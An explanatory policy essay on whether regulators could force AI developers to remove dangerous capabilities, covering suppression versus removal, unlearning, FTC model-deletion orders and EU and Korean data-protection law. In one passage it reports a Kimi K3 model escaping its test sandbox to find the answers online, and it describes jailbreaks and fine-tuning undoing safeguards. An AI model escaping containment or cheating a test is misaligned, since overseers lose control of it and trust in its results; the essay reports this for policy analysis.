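# Could regulators compel the removal of dangerous behaviors or capabilities from deployed AI models?

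## What an order could ask a developer to remove

Regulators can often order a company to repair a dangerous product or stop selling it. Some have used comparable powers on artificial intelligence (AI), making companies delete personal data and sometimes also the models they had built from it, a remedy that lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. Under an order to remove a capability, the company would instead keep its model in service, but the model would no longer be able to do one particular thing, such as write software for breaking into computers.

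Whether a regulator could compel a developer to remove a dangerous behavior or capability depends on both the law and how models work. Even a lawful order would achieve little if nobody could carry it out or check compliance.

### How a model gets its abilities

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. No programmer writes the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, describes how developers produce them in stages.

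Developers start by collecting and cleaning an enormous amount of text, images and computer code. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and when it gets something wrong, an algorithm adjusts its weights so that it does a little better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The model learns grammar, facts, programming and much else, all in the same weights.

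Post-training adjusts those weights further. Developers train the model on examples of the answers they want, or reward good outputs and penalize bad ones. Much of this shapes behavior by teaching the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. It can also add capabilities, because developers reward models for getting mathematics and code right.

Finally, developers build a system around the model, with a chat window, perhaps web access, and often a classifier, which is a separate AI system that detects and blocks prohibited requests or answers. Classifiers, refusal training and checks on account holders are all safeguards, measures that stop people from using a capability. Users sometimes get past them with a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the safeguard fails, and can then use the capability. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables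 Access Control* that refusal training and filters restrict a model's output but leave the underlying capability intact.

### An example: exploits and repairs

Suppose a regulator wants to remove a model's ability to write working software exploits but keep its ability to repair code. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use. An exploit is code that uses the flaw, for instance to take over the machine, and a patch repairs it. The model is hosted, meaning that it runs on its provider's or a partner's servers and users reach it over the internet.

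In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a new model called Claude Mythos Preview. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser but had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to write exploits. The skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching flaws.

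It is unclear whether a developer could remove a model's skill at exploiting vulnerabilities without also weakening its skill at finding and fixing them. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them", which is roughly the profile the regulator wants. But Opus 4.6 had that profile because it was a weaker model, not because anyone had removed a capability from it. Defenders also use exploits. In its tests, Anthropic asked the model to back up each bug report with a proof-of-concept exploit, which helps show that the flaw is real.

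### Five things an order can reach

Depending on its wording, an order in this example could cover any of five things, and a developer could comply fully with some versions without reducing the danger. A capability is something a model can do when a skilled user tries to elicit it, even if the model doesn't normally do it. A behavior is something a model does in ordinary use or under specified conditions, and testers measure how often it occurs.

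| What the order reaches | What the developer would have to do | What would count as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | Delete listed material, such as a collection of exploit code | The developer no longer holds the material and trains no further models on it |
| The weights as a whole | Delete the model | No copy remains with the developer or its partners |
| One capability within the weights | Make the model unable to write working exploits, and keep its skill at repair | Restoring the skill costs skilled testers about as much as teaching it to a model that never had it, and repair scores hold up |
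| A behavior | Stop the model from attacking systems in the course of other work | The measured rate, under the conditions in the order, stays below a set limit |
| The public's access | Close the model, or its exploit writing, to some or all users | The people whom the order shuts out cannot use it; the weights may stay as they are |

A developer can remove a dangerous behavior from a model without removing the underlying capability. During a test, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and found the test's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). An order against that behavior would target how often the model breaks out without being asked. The developer could reduce that rate to almost zero and still offer a model that writes exploits for anyone who requests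 one.

A regulator could order a developer to restrict access to a model without changing its weights. This is probably the easiest of the five demands to write down and to check. Anthropic restricted access without an order when it first gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at exploits as one of the main reasons. An order to delete the whole model is also simple to state, but it would remove every lawful use along with the dangerous one.

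An order to delete training data does not by itself change a model that has already learned from the data, so the regulator must also decide whether the developer has to delete the model or find a way to undo the data's effect on it.

### Why deleting data does not delete a capability

A person's records can be listed, so a developer can search a training set for them and train a new model on what is left, though in such a large set it will probably miss some. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress that this works only on the dataset, before training. Afterwards, nobody can find and erase the particular weights that hold a record, the way they could erase a database entry. In *AI Model Disgorgement*, Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2023), of Amazon's cloud business, agree that companies cannot "just delete the data", because it is very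 hard to tell how any one piece of it affected the finished model.

A developer ordered to remove a capability may have no list of material to start from. Some material is hazardous in itself, and Bogen and colleagues give the molecular structure of the smallpox virus as an example. More often the hazard comes from combining things that are harmless or useful on their own. A high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, but few people would want a model without that knowledge. They also describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licenses. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because those images included people's own photographs of the character.

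A user can also paste the removed information into a prompt, and a model that reasons well can then use it much as it could have before the removal.

Moonshot in effect tested data deletion on the exploit example. As it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, the company saw the model's exploit skill rise steadily. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security content in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning (the stage that rewards good outputs). It removed the security data from both stages, kept the general coding tasks, and compared the resulting model with one trained on all the data. Each model received the source code and compiled program for software with a recently disclosed flaw, such as the Linux kernel, plus a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

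The version with all the data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the version without the security data solved 81.0 percent. Constantin reports that the older K3 had solved 33.3 percent. The version without the security data would have satisfied an order for Moonshot to delete that data from these stages, but it would have fallen far short of an order to remove the capability.

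Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It was not trying to remove all cyber capability. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, so it presumably started with whatever K3 had learned from security data.

Filtering the training data from the start may work better. Roland and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 5 billion weights with and without texts from specialist fields, including nuclear physics and cybersecurity. The filtered models did worse in the missing fields, by a margin that grew with model size, and lost little elsewhere. This is encouraging, but the study measured how well the models predict text in a field, not whether they can do things like break into a browser. Filtering also requires training a new model, which is an expensive way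 to change one that people are already using. And the researchers warn that when an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with wanted ones, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. Writing exploits and repairing code seem to overlap in this way.

Bogen and colleagues advise policymakers to give up on models that can do "everything but X". This seems right as a warning against expecting precise removal, but it doesn't rule out an order that accepts some loss of repair skill as a side effect.

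### Suppression and removal

A developer that wants to keep its model has two ways to deal with a capability. Suppression leaves the capability in the weights but keeps it from showing in normal use. Removal takes it out of the weights, so that restoring it costs about as much as teaching it to a model that never had it. (Bogen and colleagues use the same words slightly differently: for them removal concerns the effect of training data, and suppression concerns outputs.)

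All safeguards suppress capabilities rather than remove them, and the suppressed capabilities can be substantial. British and American government testers tried several models on 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. TechInformed reports that they ran the closed American models with system-level safeguards off, while the public versions have them on. The strongest models in the comparison got the engine to run arbitrary code on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. A member of the public who saw only refusals might well conclude that such models could not do this.

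Unlearning methods aim to make a trained model lose the effect of certain data or knowledge without training it again from the start. Often they only suppress that effect. Roland and colleagues applied one such method to a model with 800 million weights, and the model got worse at the specialist fields they had targeted. They then trained it briefly on 512 passages from a targeted field, which reversed most of the effect. Models that had never seen the field's texts gained much less from the same training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned material coming back even after further training on harmless text that does not contain it. That should not happen if the model had really lost the material.

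Removal is therefore a matter of how much data and computing power it would take to teach the model the capability again. With enough of both, somebody can reteach a model almost anything, and Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery even in models that never saw the data. An order that the capability never return would be impossible to satisfy. A more workable order would require testers to compare the treated model with a reference model, a similar one they know lacks the capability, and check whether teaching exploit writing takes about as much data and computing power for both.

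### Hosted and open-weight models

How much protection suppression gives depends on who holds the weights. With a hosted model, only the provider and perhaps a partner hold them. Users can only send requests and receive answers, so a good classifier may keep nearly all of them from reaching a capability the model still has. If the classifier fails, the provider can roll out a fix to everyone at once. Jailbreaks and theft of the weights remain problems. So do the services through which some providers let customers train a model further for their own purposes, since a little training brought the "unlearned" material back.

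An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls it trivial to disable external safeguards, such as content filters, on these models. Websites that host the files can take them down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real barrier for casual users, but this doesn't affect copies people already have. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. For these models, only removing the dangerous capability itself offers much protection, and the developer has to do so before release.

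If a regulator made one provider remove exploit writing from its hosted model, people who wanted that capability could probably download an open-weight model with comparable skill within a year, unless the developers of open-weight models had to remove it too. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading closed models.

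## What US consumer-protection orders have made companies delete

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, has been ordering companies to delete algorithms since 2019. It acts mostly under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. That wording covers a company that misleads people about what it does with their photos, even though it was written long before AI models were trained on personal data.

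Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from "any algorithm developed using it" (quoted in *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a 2024 guide to these orders by the law firm Mintz). Earlier privacy orders let companies keep the algorithms even when they had to delete the data, according to another law firm, Weil (2021).

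### The orders from 2019 to 2024

The series starts with the FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data through an app. Later orders went to Everalbum, which made a photo-storage app; WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its children's weight-management service, Kurbo; Ring, which makes home security cameras; and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

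| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete, besides the data | Deadline | Who confirmed the deletion | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | It deceived Facebook users to get their data | "any algorithms or equations" that came wholly or partly from the data | 10 days after the order took effect | The company, in a sworn statement within 30 days | None |
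| Everalbum, 2021 | It misled users about face recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | Models developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric data | 90 days | The company, in a sworn statement | None |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | They collected children's data without parents' permission | Models developed "in whole or in part" with the children's data | 90 days | The companies, in a sworn statement | $1.5 million civil penalty |
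| Ring, 2023 | Staff and contractors could watch customers' videos, and security was poor | Models that Ring could reasonably identify as built from staff review of recordings made before March 2018 | 90 days, unless deletion was "technically infeasible" | The company, in a sworn statement; the chief executive for any claim that deletion was infeasible | $5.8 million, for refunds |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Its facial recognition wrongly flagged shoppers as criminals | Models "derived in whole or in part" from shoppers' images | 45 days | The company, in a sworn statement | None |

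All five orders describe a model by the data that went into it. None asks what the model can do.

The orders vary in how far they reach beyond the company. Cambridge Analytica had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data. A footnote to the FTC's opinion in that case mentions parallel settlements that made Alexander Nix, the firm's former chief executive, and Aleksandr Kogan, who developed the app, destroy algorithms too. The FTC's *Decision and Order* against Rite Aid goes further. Within 60 days, the company had to find every third party, other than government bodies, that had received the images or models built from them, tell them to delete everything, and demand written confirmation. It then had to forward the replies to the FTC. But those third parties had not signed the settlement, so Rite Aid could do little more than instruct them.

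The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) against Ring is the most lenient of these orders. It covers only models that Ring could identify, and Ring could keep one if its chief executive swore that deletion was technically infeasible and gave a reasonable explanation. A file can always be deleted, so the exception was presumably meant for models so entangled with other products that Ring could not remove them separately. A provider of a large general-purpose model would want the same clause.

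In 2024 the FTC imposed similar terms on two companies that sold data. X-Mode had sold precise location data that could reveal visits to places such as clinics and churches. It had to delete its past location data and the products built from it, unless it obtained consent or made the data anonymous or non-sensitive. The antivirus company Avast had promised to protect its users from tracking while its subsidiary Jumpshot sold their browsing histories. Avast paid $16.5 million and had to delete the data it had passed to Jumpshot and any products or algorithms Jumpshot had derived from that data.

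Few, if any, of the companies in this series seem to have lost a model they still needed. Everalbum's business arm, Paravision, sold face recognition to other companies. A spokesperson told The Register (in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database) that in September 2020, months before the settlement, Paravision had released a new model that used no Ever users' data. Rite Aid had stopped using its system more than three years earlier, according to Alder, and rejected the FTC's account of it. Avast had shut down Jumpshot in 2020. A commentary on JD Supra notes that nothing indicated which algorithms the clause in Kurbo's order covered, or whether there were any. These orders are therefore weak evidence of how a company would react if a regulator told it to delete a model its business depended on.

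### The Everalbum order, clause by clause

According to the FTC, Everalbum told users of its Ever app that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. But it turned the feature on for everyone outside three US states and the European Union, and those users could not turn it off. The FTC released its *Agreement Containing Consent Order* for public comment in January 2021 and finalized it unchanged in May.

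The order's opening definitions cover every model or algorithm that the company built, even partly, with biometric information from Ever's users. They call these "Affected Work Product" and count an ordinary photograph of a face as biometric information. Read literally, these definitions would require the company to delete a model if its training set included even one user's photo, however many other photos the company had obtained properly.

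Part I of the order forbids Everalbum to misrepresent how it collects, uses or deletes personal information. Under Part II, before the company uses anyone's biometric information to train or alter a face recognition model, it must tell that person every intended purpose, separately from its privacy policy, and get their express consent. The order does not ban face recognition as a dangerous capability, so Everalbum could build the same kind of model again from photos that people had agreed to provide.

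Part III sets out the deletions:

- Within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts.
- Within 90 days, the face embeddings (strings of numbers that summarize a face) of users who had not given express consent.
- Within 90 days, any Affected Work Product.

After each deletion, the company had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, confirming that it had deleted the material. It could keep anything that a government agency had requested or that another law or a court required it to keep, for instance as evidence in a lawsuit. But it had to describe what it was keeping and why, and delete it once the obligation ended.

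Parts IV to VII of the order cover supervision. For ten years, Everalbum had to give a copy of the order to its directors and to managers whose work the order affected, and collect signed receipts. After one year, it had to send the FTC a sworn report on how it was complying with each part. It had to report a merger, sale or bankruptcy filing within 14 days, so it could not easily escape the order by changing its corporate form. It also had to create and keep "all records necessary to demonstrate full compliance".

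The FTC could demand further sworn reports and records, which Everalbum had to produce within ten days. FTC staff could pose as customers, use the agency's ordinary powers to compel evidence, and interview anyone at the company who agreed to talk. The order runs for 20 years, or longer if the FTC goes to court over a violation. Everalbum accepted that it might owe civil penalties for each breach.

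### What the FTC could check, and what it took on trust

The FTC could test much of this from outside the company. Someone posing as a customer could install an app and see whether a proper consent screen appeared before face recognition started.

The FTC had no comparable way to check that a model was gone. Everalbum itself determined which of its models the order covered, deleted them and swore that it had. The order did not require the company to submit a list of all its models, show what data each was trained on, or open its servers for inspection. The FTC could have asked for some of this later, but it would have needed a reason to suspect something, and a spare copy of a model on an employee's drive gives no outward sign. Deleting the photos may have made checking harder, since anyone who suspected that a later model was trained on them would want them for comparison.

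A sworn statement still provides some assurance, because a lie would expose the person who signed it to prosecution and the company to penalties, and in most companies several engineers would know the truth. An honest mistake is probably the larger risk, such as overlooking a backup or a newer model that was built from an old one.

The FTC has asked for stronger proof on matters other than model deletion. Ring must have independent assessors examine its privacy and security program every two years for two decades. The FTC can reject Ring's choice of assessor, and the assessors may not base any finding mainly on what Ring's management says. But they have no duty to check that the models are gone. For deletion, the FTC relies on the company's sworn statement and the chief executive's yearly certification that Ring is following the whole order. The Cambridge Analytica order came closer to an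 inspection. It let the FTC copy documents and computer equipment holding information about the company's role and assets, and get the passwords.

The fullest public evidence that any model was deleted is Paravision's compliance report. World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* recounts that the FTC agreed to release the report, with commercial secrets redacted, after a privacy group requested it. According to Mintz, Paravision confirmed in the report that it had deleted the Affected Work Product. Mintz takes this to show that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms, which is probably true, although the evidence is the company's own statement.

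There appears to be no public record that the FTC independently verified that any of these companies had deleted a model. It also does not seem to have taken anyone to court for breaking a deletion clause. It's possible that every company complied, or that nobody checked carefully.

The FTC pursues violations of other kinds of order, sometimes many years later. In January 2026 it asked a court to hold payment processors in contempt of a 2015 order, according to a speech by the head of its consumer-protection bureau (Mufarrige, 2026). Its case against Rite Aid also rested partly on an alleged violation of a 2010 order. Such violations are easier to detect than a failure to delete a model, because customers who lose money complain and data breaches tend to come out, while someone whose photo helped train a model has no way of knowing whether the model still exists.

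### The legal footing

The FTC can bring an administrative case and issue an order itself, as with Everalbum and Rite Aid, or ask a federal court for an injunction under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, as with Ring. The Act does not mention deleting algorithms. Slaughter traced the authority to the agency's power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law".

No court seems to have ruled on whether she was right. Cambridge Analytica did not oppose the FTC's motion, and the other companies settled. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations and gave up its right to have a court review the order. A judge signed the Ring order after both sides had agreed to its terms. Companies settle for many reasons, including legal costs and bad publicity, so these orders don't establish what the FTC could impose on a company that refused. Such a company could contest the FTC's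 authority to order the remedy or argue that the order is too vague to enforce, as LabMD did successfully in 2018 against a data-security order.

The most relevant Supreme Court decision is *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), although it did not involve AI. For decades the FTC had used Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to recover consumers' money. The Court held unanimously that the section, which mentions only injunctions, does not allow this. To recover money, the FTC must now generally use Section 19, and often has to win an administrative case first. The Ring settlement reflects this change. According to its opening paragraph, the two sides are settling so that the FTC does not have to go through both stages.

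*AMG* was about money, so the FTC can still argue that an injunction may include the destruction of a model. But the Court also read Section 13(b) as a power to stop violations rather than undo their results. A company could argue that destroying a model because of how the company built it would undo the results of a past violation, much as taking its profits would. Calling the remedy "disgorgement" doesn't help the FTC, because lawyers use that word for giving up ill-gotten profits. The agency could reply that every further use of the model prolongs the original violation.

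An order to remove a dangerous capability would be easier to defend on this point, because its whole purpose is to prevent future harm. But the FTC would still have to prove that the company broke the law, and building a model that can write exploits is not obviously unfair or deceptive.

Section 5 also does not let the FTC seek civil penalties for a first offense, as the agency explained in a letter about the Everalbum case. WW and Kurbo paid a penalty because they had allegedly violated a separate law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which allows civil penalties. In the Everalbum settlement, the FTC took nothing of value from the company except data and models.

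### Too much, or the wrong thing

Critics worry first that the remedy may be disproportionate. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021), two business lawyers, describe the Everalbum settlement as forcing a company to delete intellectual property as well as data. For a face recognition model trained largely on one app's photos, that loss is at least roughly proportionate to the wrong. But a general-purpose model learns from so many examples that its developer can hardly be sure all of them were lawful. If the words "in whole or in part" applied to such a model as they did to Everalbum's, one unlawful dataset could force the developer to delete the entire model, including what it had learned from lawful material.

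The legal scholar Christina Lee raises a different objection in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*. She argues that the term "algorithmic disgorgement" now covers two remedies. One responds to harm done in making a model, such as taking people's data without consent, and rests on the idea that wrongdoers should give up their gains. The other responds to harm done in using a model and is closer to a product recall. Lee thinks both often burden the wrong companies, because many companies usually contribute to one AI system. Deleting a shared model can hurt customers who did nothing wrong, while a supplier who was partly to blame loses little.

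The Rite Aid case illustrates her point fairly well. The FTC complained that the company's system misidentified people, but the deletion clause covered only models derived from Rite Aid's images. It would not have covered an equally inaccurate algorithm that a supplier had trained on other images.

Deletion can also come too late to matter. People whose faces Everalbum used to train its model got no money, and by the time of the settlement the company had a replacement model to sell.

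Defenders of the remedy argue that letting companies keep their models would be worse. In his *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2021) wrote that the FTC must "deprive wrongdoers of technologies they build" through unlawful collection of people's images. A company that deletes the data but keeps the model still has what it wanted from the data, and without a fine for a first offense it would have little reason to ask permission next time. This argument is persuasive where the data was the source of the company's advantage. It has little bearing on a hazardous capability, which a developer may well have built from lawfully obtained material. In that case there is no unlawful gain to take away, and the regulator has to justify removal by the danger the capability poses.

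### The FTC since 2025

The FTC came closest to an order about what an AI product can produce in its case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing service. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that subscribers could generate fake reviews in bulk with a feature that wrote customer reviews. It approved a settlement that December, over two commissioners' dissents. The settlement barred Rytr from offering any service "dedicated to" or advertised for writing reviews or testimonials.

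Even this order concerned access, in the sense used in the exploit example. It required Rytr to withdraw a feature but not to make the underlying model unable to write reviews. A subscriber could presumably still have asked a general writing tool for a review.

The Rytr settlement lasted about a year. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, 2025 the FTC set the settlement aside with Rytr's consent, by a vote of 2 to 0. Inside Privacy describes this as the agency's first action on that instruction. Andrew Ferguson, one of the commissioners who had dissented from the original settlement, was by then the FTC's chairman.

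The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* relies mainly on the legal argument that Rytr had never violated Section 5. The first of the original complaint's two theories was that Rytr gave others the means to deceive. The FTC now accepts that this can be illegal in at least three situations: when a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, when a product is deceptive by nature, and when the supplier knows or has reason to know that a customer will use it to break the law. It found none of these in the complaint. The tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had published them or that Rytr knew of any deception.

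The second theory was unfairness. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC now found that the complaint had failed to show likely injury and had disregarded the benefits. Quoting Ferguson's dissent, it said the original reasoning would apply equally to the makers of pencils, printers and typewriters.

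The comparison with pencils goes too far because an AI tool, unlike a pencil, can write a thousand plausible reviews by itself. The point about evidence is stronger. An agency that wants to restrict a capability because customers might misuse it should be able to show that some of them are doing so or are likely to. Mintz (2026) concludes that the FTC does not consider an AI tool improper merely because it could be misused. Mintz also reports that a December 2025 executive order directed the agency to clarify how Section 5 applies to AI models.

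This reading of the law could change again. The FTC says it has "broad discretion" to decide when the public interest calls for reopening an order, and new commissioners could use that discretion differently. A developer under a 20-year order to suppress a capability would have good reason to wait for the next election, in case new commissioners agree to reopen the order.

The FTC has also become less inclined to order companies to delete models. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see the deletion of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", according to *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026). The Law360 version adds that he would consider "all options" but wanted a remedy to "actually solve the problem". The same day, the FTC published a settlement in which the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas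 agreed to stop allegedly deceptive handling of personal data.

That case did lead to the deletion of models. In 2014 OkCupid gave users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company, without telling the users. Tech and Business' *Clarifai deletes 3M OkCupid photos after FTC privacy settlement* reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7, 2026 that it had deleted about three million photos and the facial recognition models trained on them. The settlement was with the dating companies, so Clarifai seems to have deleted them without being ordered to. Again, the evidence of deletion is the company's own certification, made twelve years after OkCupid shared the photos.

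The FTC still orders companies to delete data, but it does not appear to have ordered any company to delete a model since the change of administration in January 2025. In June 2026, it ordered an education technology company to delete data after a breach exposed the records of more than 10.1 million students (Mealey's, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*, 2026).

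### From unlawful data to harmful use

Rite Aid is the most useful of these cases for a regulator interested in capabilities, because the alleged wrong was what the system did to people. In hundreds of stores, the system compared shoppers' faces with images of people the company suspected of crimes. When it matched the wrong person, staff might follow an innocent customer around the shop, order them to leave or call the police. According to the Mintz guide, the case was the first in which the FTC used its power over unfair practices against an allegedly discriminatory use of AI.

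Besides requiring deletion, the FTC banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years and set rules for any similar system it might use afterwards. Rite Aid would have to test such a system before using it and at least once a year after that, under conditions close to those in its shops. The tests had to measure how often the system was wrong and whether the errors fell more heavily on people of a particular race, sex or age. Rite Aid could not use the system without sound scientific evidence that it was likely to be accurate. The company also had to stop using the system if it had reason to believe that errors risked serious harm to customers and could not promptly fix the problem.

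These conditions regulate how often the system makes mistakes in use, which is a behavior. A regulator could adapt them for a model that attacks other computers while doing its work, by requiring the provider to test it in realistic conditions before release and every year, and to take it out of service if the attacks continue. But the Rite Aid order sets no maximum error rate, and it leaves the company to run the tests and judge the results. An order for an AI model would need to set a maximum rate for the behavior and preferably have someone other than the provider measure it.

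The conditions would carry over less well to a capability such as writing exploits. Rite Aid's system did harm by making mistakes in its intended use, whereas a model that writes exploits does harm when it works correctly for a customer who misuses it. Acting against such a model would rely on a theory close to the one the FTC abandoned in Rytr. Rite Aid was also a user of the technology, so the FTC could order it to stop using the system without requiring anyone to repair the algorithm.

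A developer also could not prove removal the way these companies proved deletion. An executive can honestly swear that the company has erased a file, because its engineers know where the copies were. The executive would have to rely on tests to swear that a deployed model can no longer write a working exploit, and testers may fail to bring out the skill only because they didn't try hard enough.

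## Deletion under data-protection and copyright law

The FTC could order companies to delete models without deciding what the models contained, because its orders covered anything built from misused data. In European data-protection and copyright law, a claim against a finished model usually depends on whether the model still contains someone's personal data or copyrighted work. If it does, the law may treat the weights much like an unlawful database or a pirated book. Otherwise, the developer may be able to keep the model and delete only the training data.

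With the right prompt, some models output passages from their training data almost word for word, which researchers call memorization. These models must store the passages in some sense, although nobody can read a name or a song lyric directly from the weights. Authorities and courts disagree about whether this counts as storage under the law.

### Erasure under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It binds "controllers", the companies and other bodies that decide why and how to process personal data. Article 17 gives people the right to have a controller erase data about them in certain situations, such as when they withdraw the consent the controller relied on or when the controller processed the data unlawfully. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, legal claims and some research.

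Article 58 of the GDPR lets national data-protection authorities demand information, carry out audits and enter a company's premises. When they find an infringement, they can order the company to change how it processes data, ban the processing temporarily or permanently, or order the company to erase the data, even if nobody has asked it to. They can also impose a fine, which for the more serious infringements can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike the FTC under Section 5, they can fine a company for a first offense.

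Neither article mentions AI models. Bogen and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers often take Article 17 to cover a model trained on a person's data as well as the data itself, but that this reading is still in dispute. They think requiring a whole model to be deleted at one person's request would probably be an extreme reading of the article, since the model was also trained on data from thousands of other people. They add that a request to delete training data may be unrelated to what the model outputs about the person.

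### When a model counts as anonymous

In September 2024 Ireland's authority referred the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes all the national authorities. The EDPB issued its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that December. The opinion is guidance for the authorities, which must still judge each model on its facts.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so developers benefit if their models count as anonymous. The EDPB concluded that not every model does, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even when the developer never meant the model to reveal any. A model trained on recordings of a person's voice in order to mimic it, for example, is plainly not anonymous.

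For other models, the EDPB set a two-part test. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. An authority must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, including their cost, the time they take and the technology available. A model could therefore pass the test and later fail it if someone invents a better way to extract data.

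The result also depends on who can access the model. An authority may expect tougher testing of a model open to the public than of one only a company's employees can use. Measures affecting a model's outputs suppress data without removing it, in the terms used for the exploit example. The EDPB points out that such measures may make it harder to get data through queries but do not stop someone who has the model itself.

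The developer has to supply the evidence. An authority can look at how the developer chose and filtered its sources, and whether it used a training method such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model. It can also look at how well the model resisted known attacks, such as membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. The EDPB warns that passing such tests "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". If the authority cannot confirm from the developer's documents that the measures worked, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, whereas the FTC accepted a sworn statement.

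### When an authority can order a model erased

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says that if a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, an authority may fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is impossible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, as long as this is proportionate. The authority can weigh the risk to the people affected, the seriousness of the infringement, the amount of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It can also consider whether the developer could correct the problem another way, such as by retraining the model.

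A company that deploys another developer's model has to check that the developer built it lawfully. The company cannot easily claim ignorance if an authority or court has already found an infringement.

The EDPB and the FTC differ on models that no longer contain personal data. If a developer processed data unlawfully but then made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful processing should not affect its later use. A data-protection authority can still punish that processing. Under an order like Everalbum's, the same developer would have had to delete the model because it was built with unlawfully processed data.

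### South Korea: a credit-scoring model

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) appears to have gone further than any European authority. In January 2025 it announced that it had ordered Alipay's Singapore company to destroy a model that estimated whether customers of Apple's App Store would have enough money to cover their purchases (PIPC, 2025). The Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat* reports that Apple used the model's scores to decide whether to approve payments and whether to bill purchases one at a time or in batches.

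The data came from Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service. Between April and July 2018, it three times sent Alipay information about some 16 million users to help build the model. The information included scrambled phone numbers and email addresses, account balances and recent payments. From June 2019 to May 2024, Kakao Pay sent more data every day, covering about 40 million people. Many of them used Android phones and had no reason to expect that an Apple contractor was scoring them. The PIPC found that Kakao Pay had not obtained proper consent and fined it 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million). It fined Apple 2.4 billion won, mainly for failing to tell users about Alipay's role.

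The PIPC justified its order to Alipay as addressing "the root cause of violations". It cited the unlawful data that went into the model and did not discuss whether the model still contained any of it. This is the FTC's reasoning rather than the EDPB's. The case was also a fairly easy one for deletion, because the model had a single purpose and Kakao Pay was the only Korean payment service for which Alipay calculated these scores.

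There appears to be no public report that Alipay destroyed the model. The PIPC's announcement gives no deadline and no method of checking. The daily transfers had stopped eight months earlier, so the model may have been of little use by then. The PIPC was more demanding in April 2025, when it ordered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to delete data it had sent abroad and undergo follow-up audits, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*.

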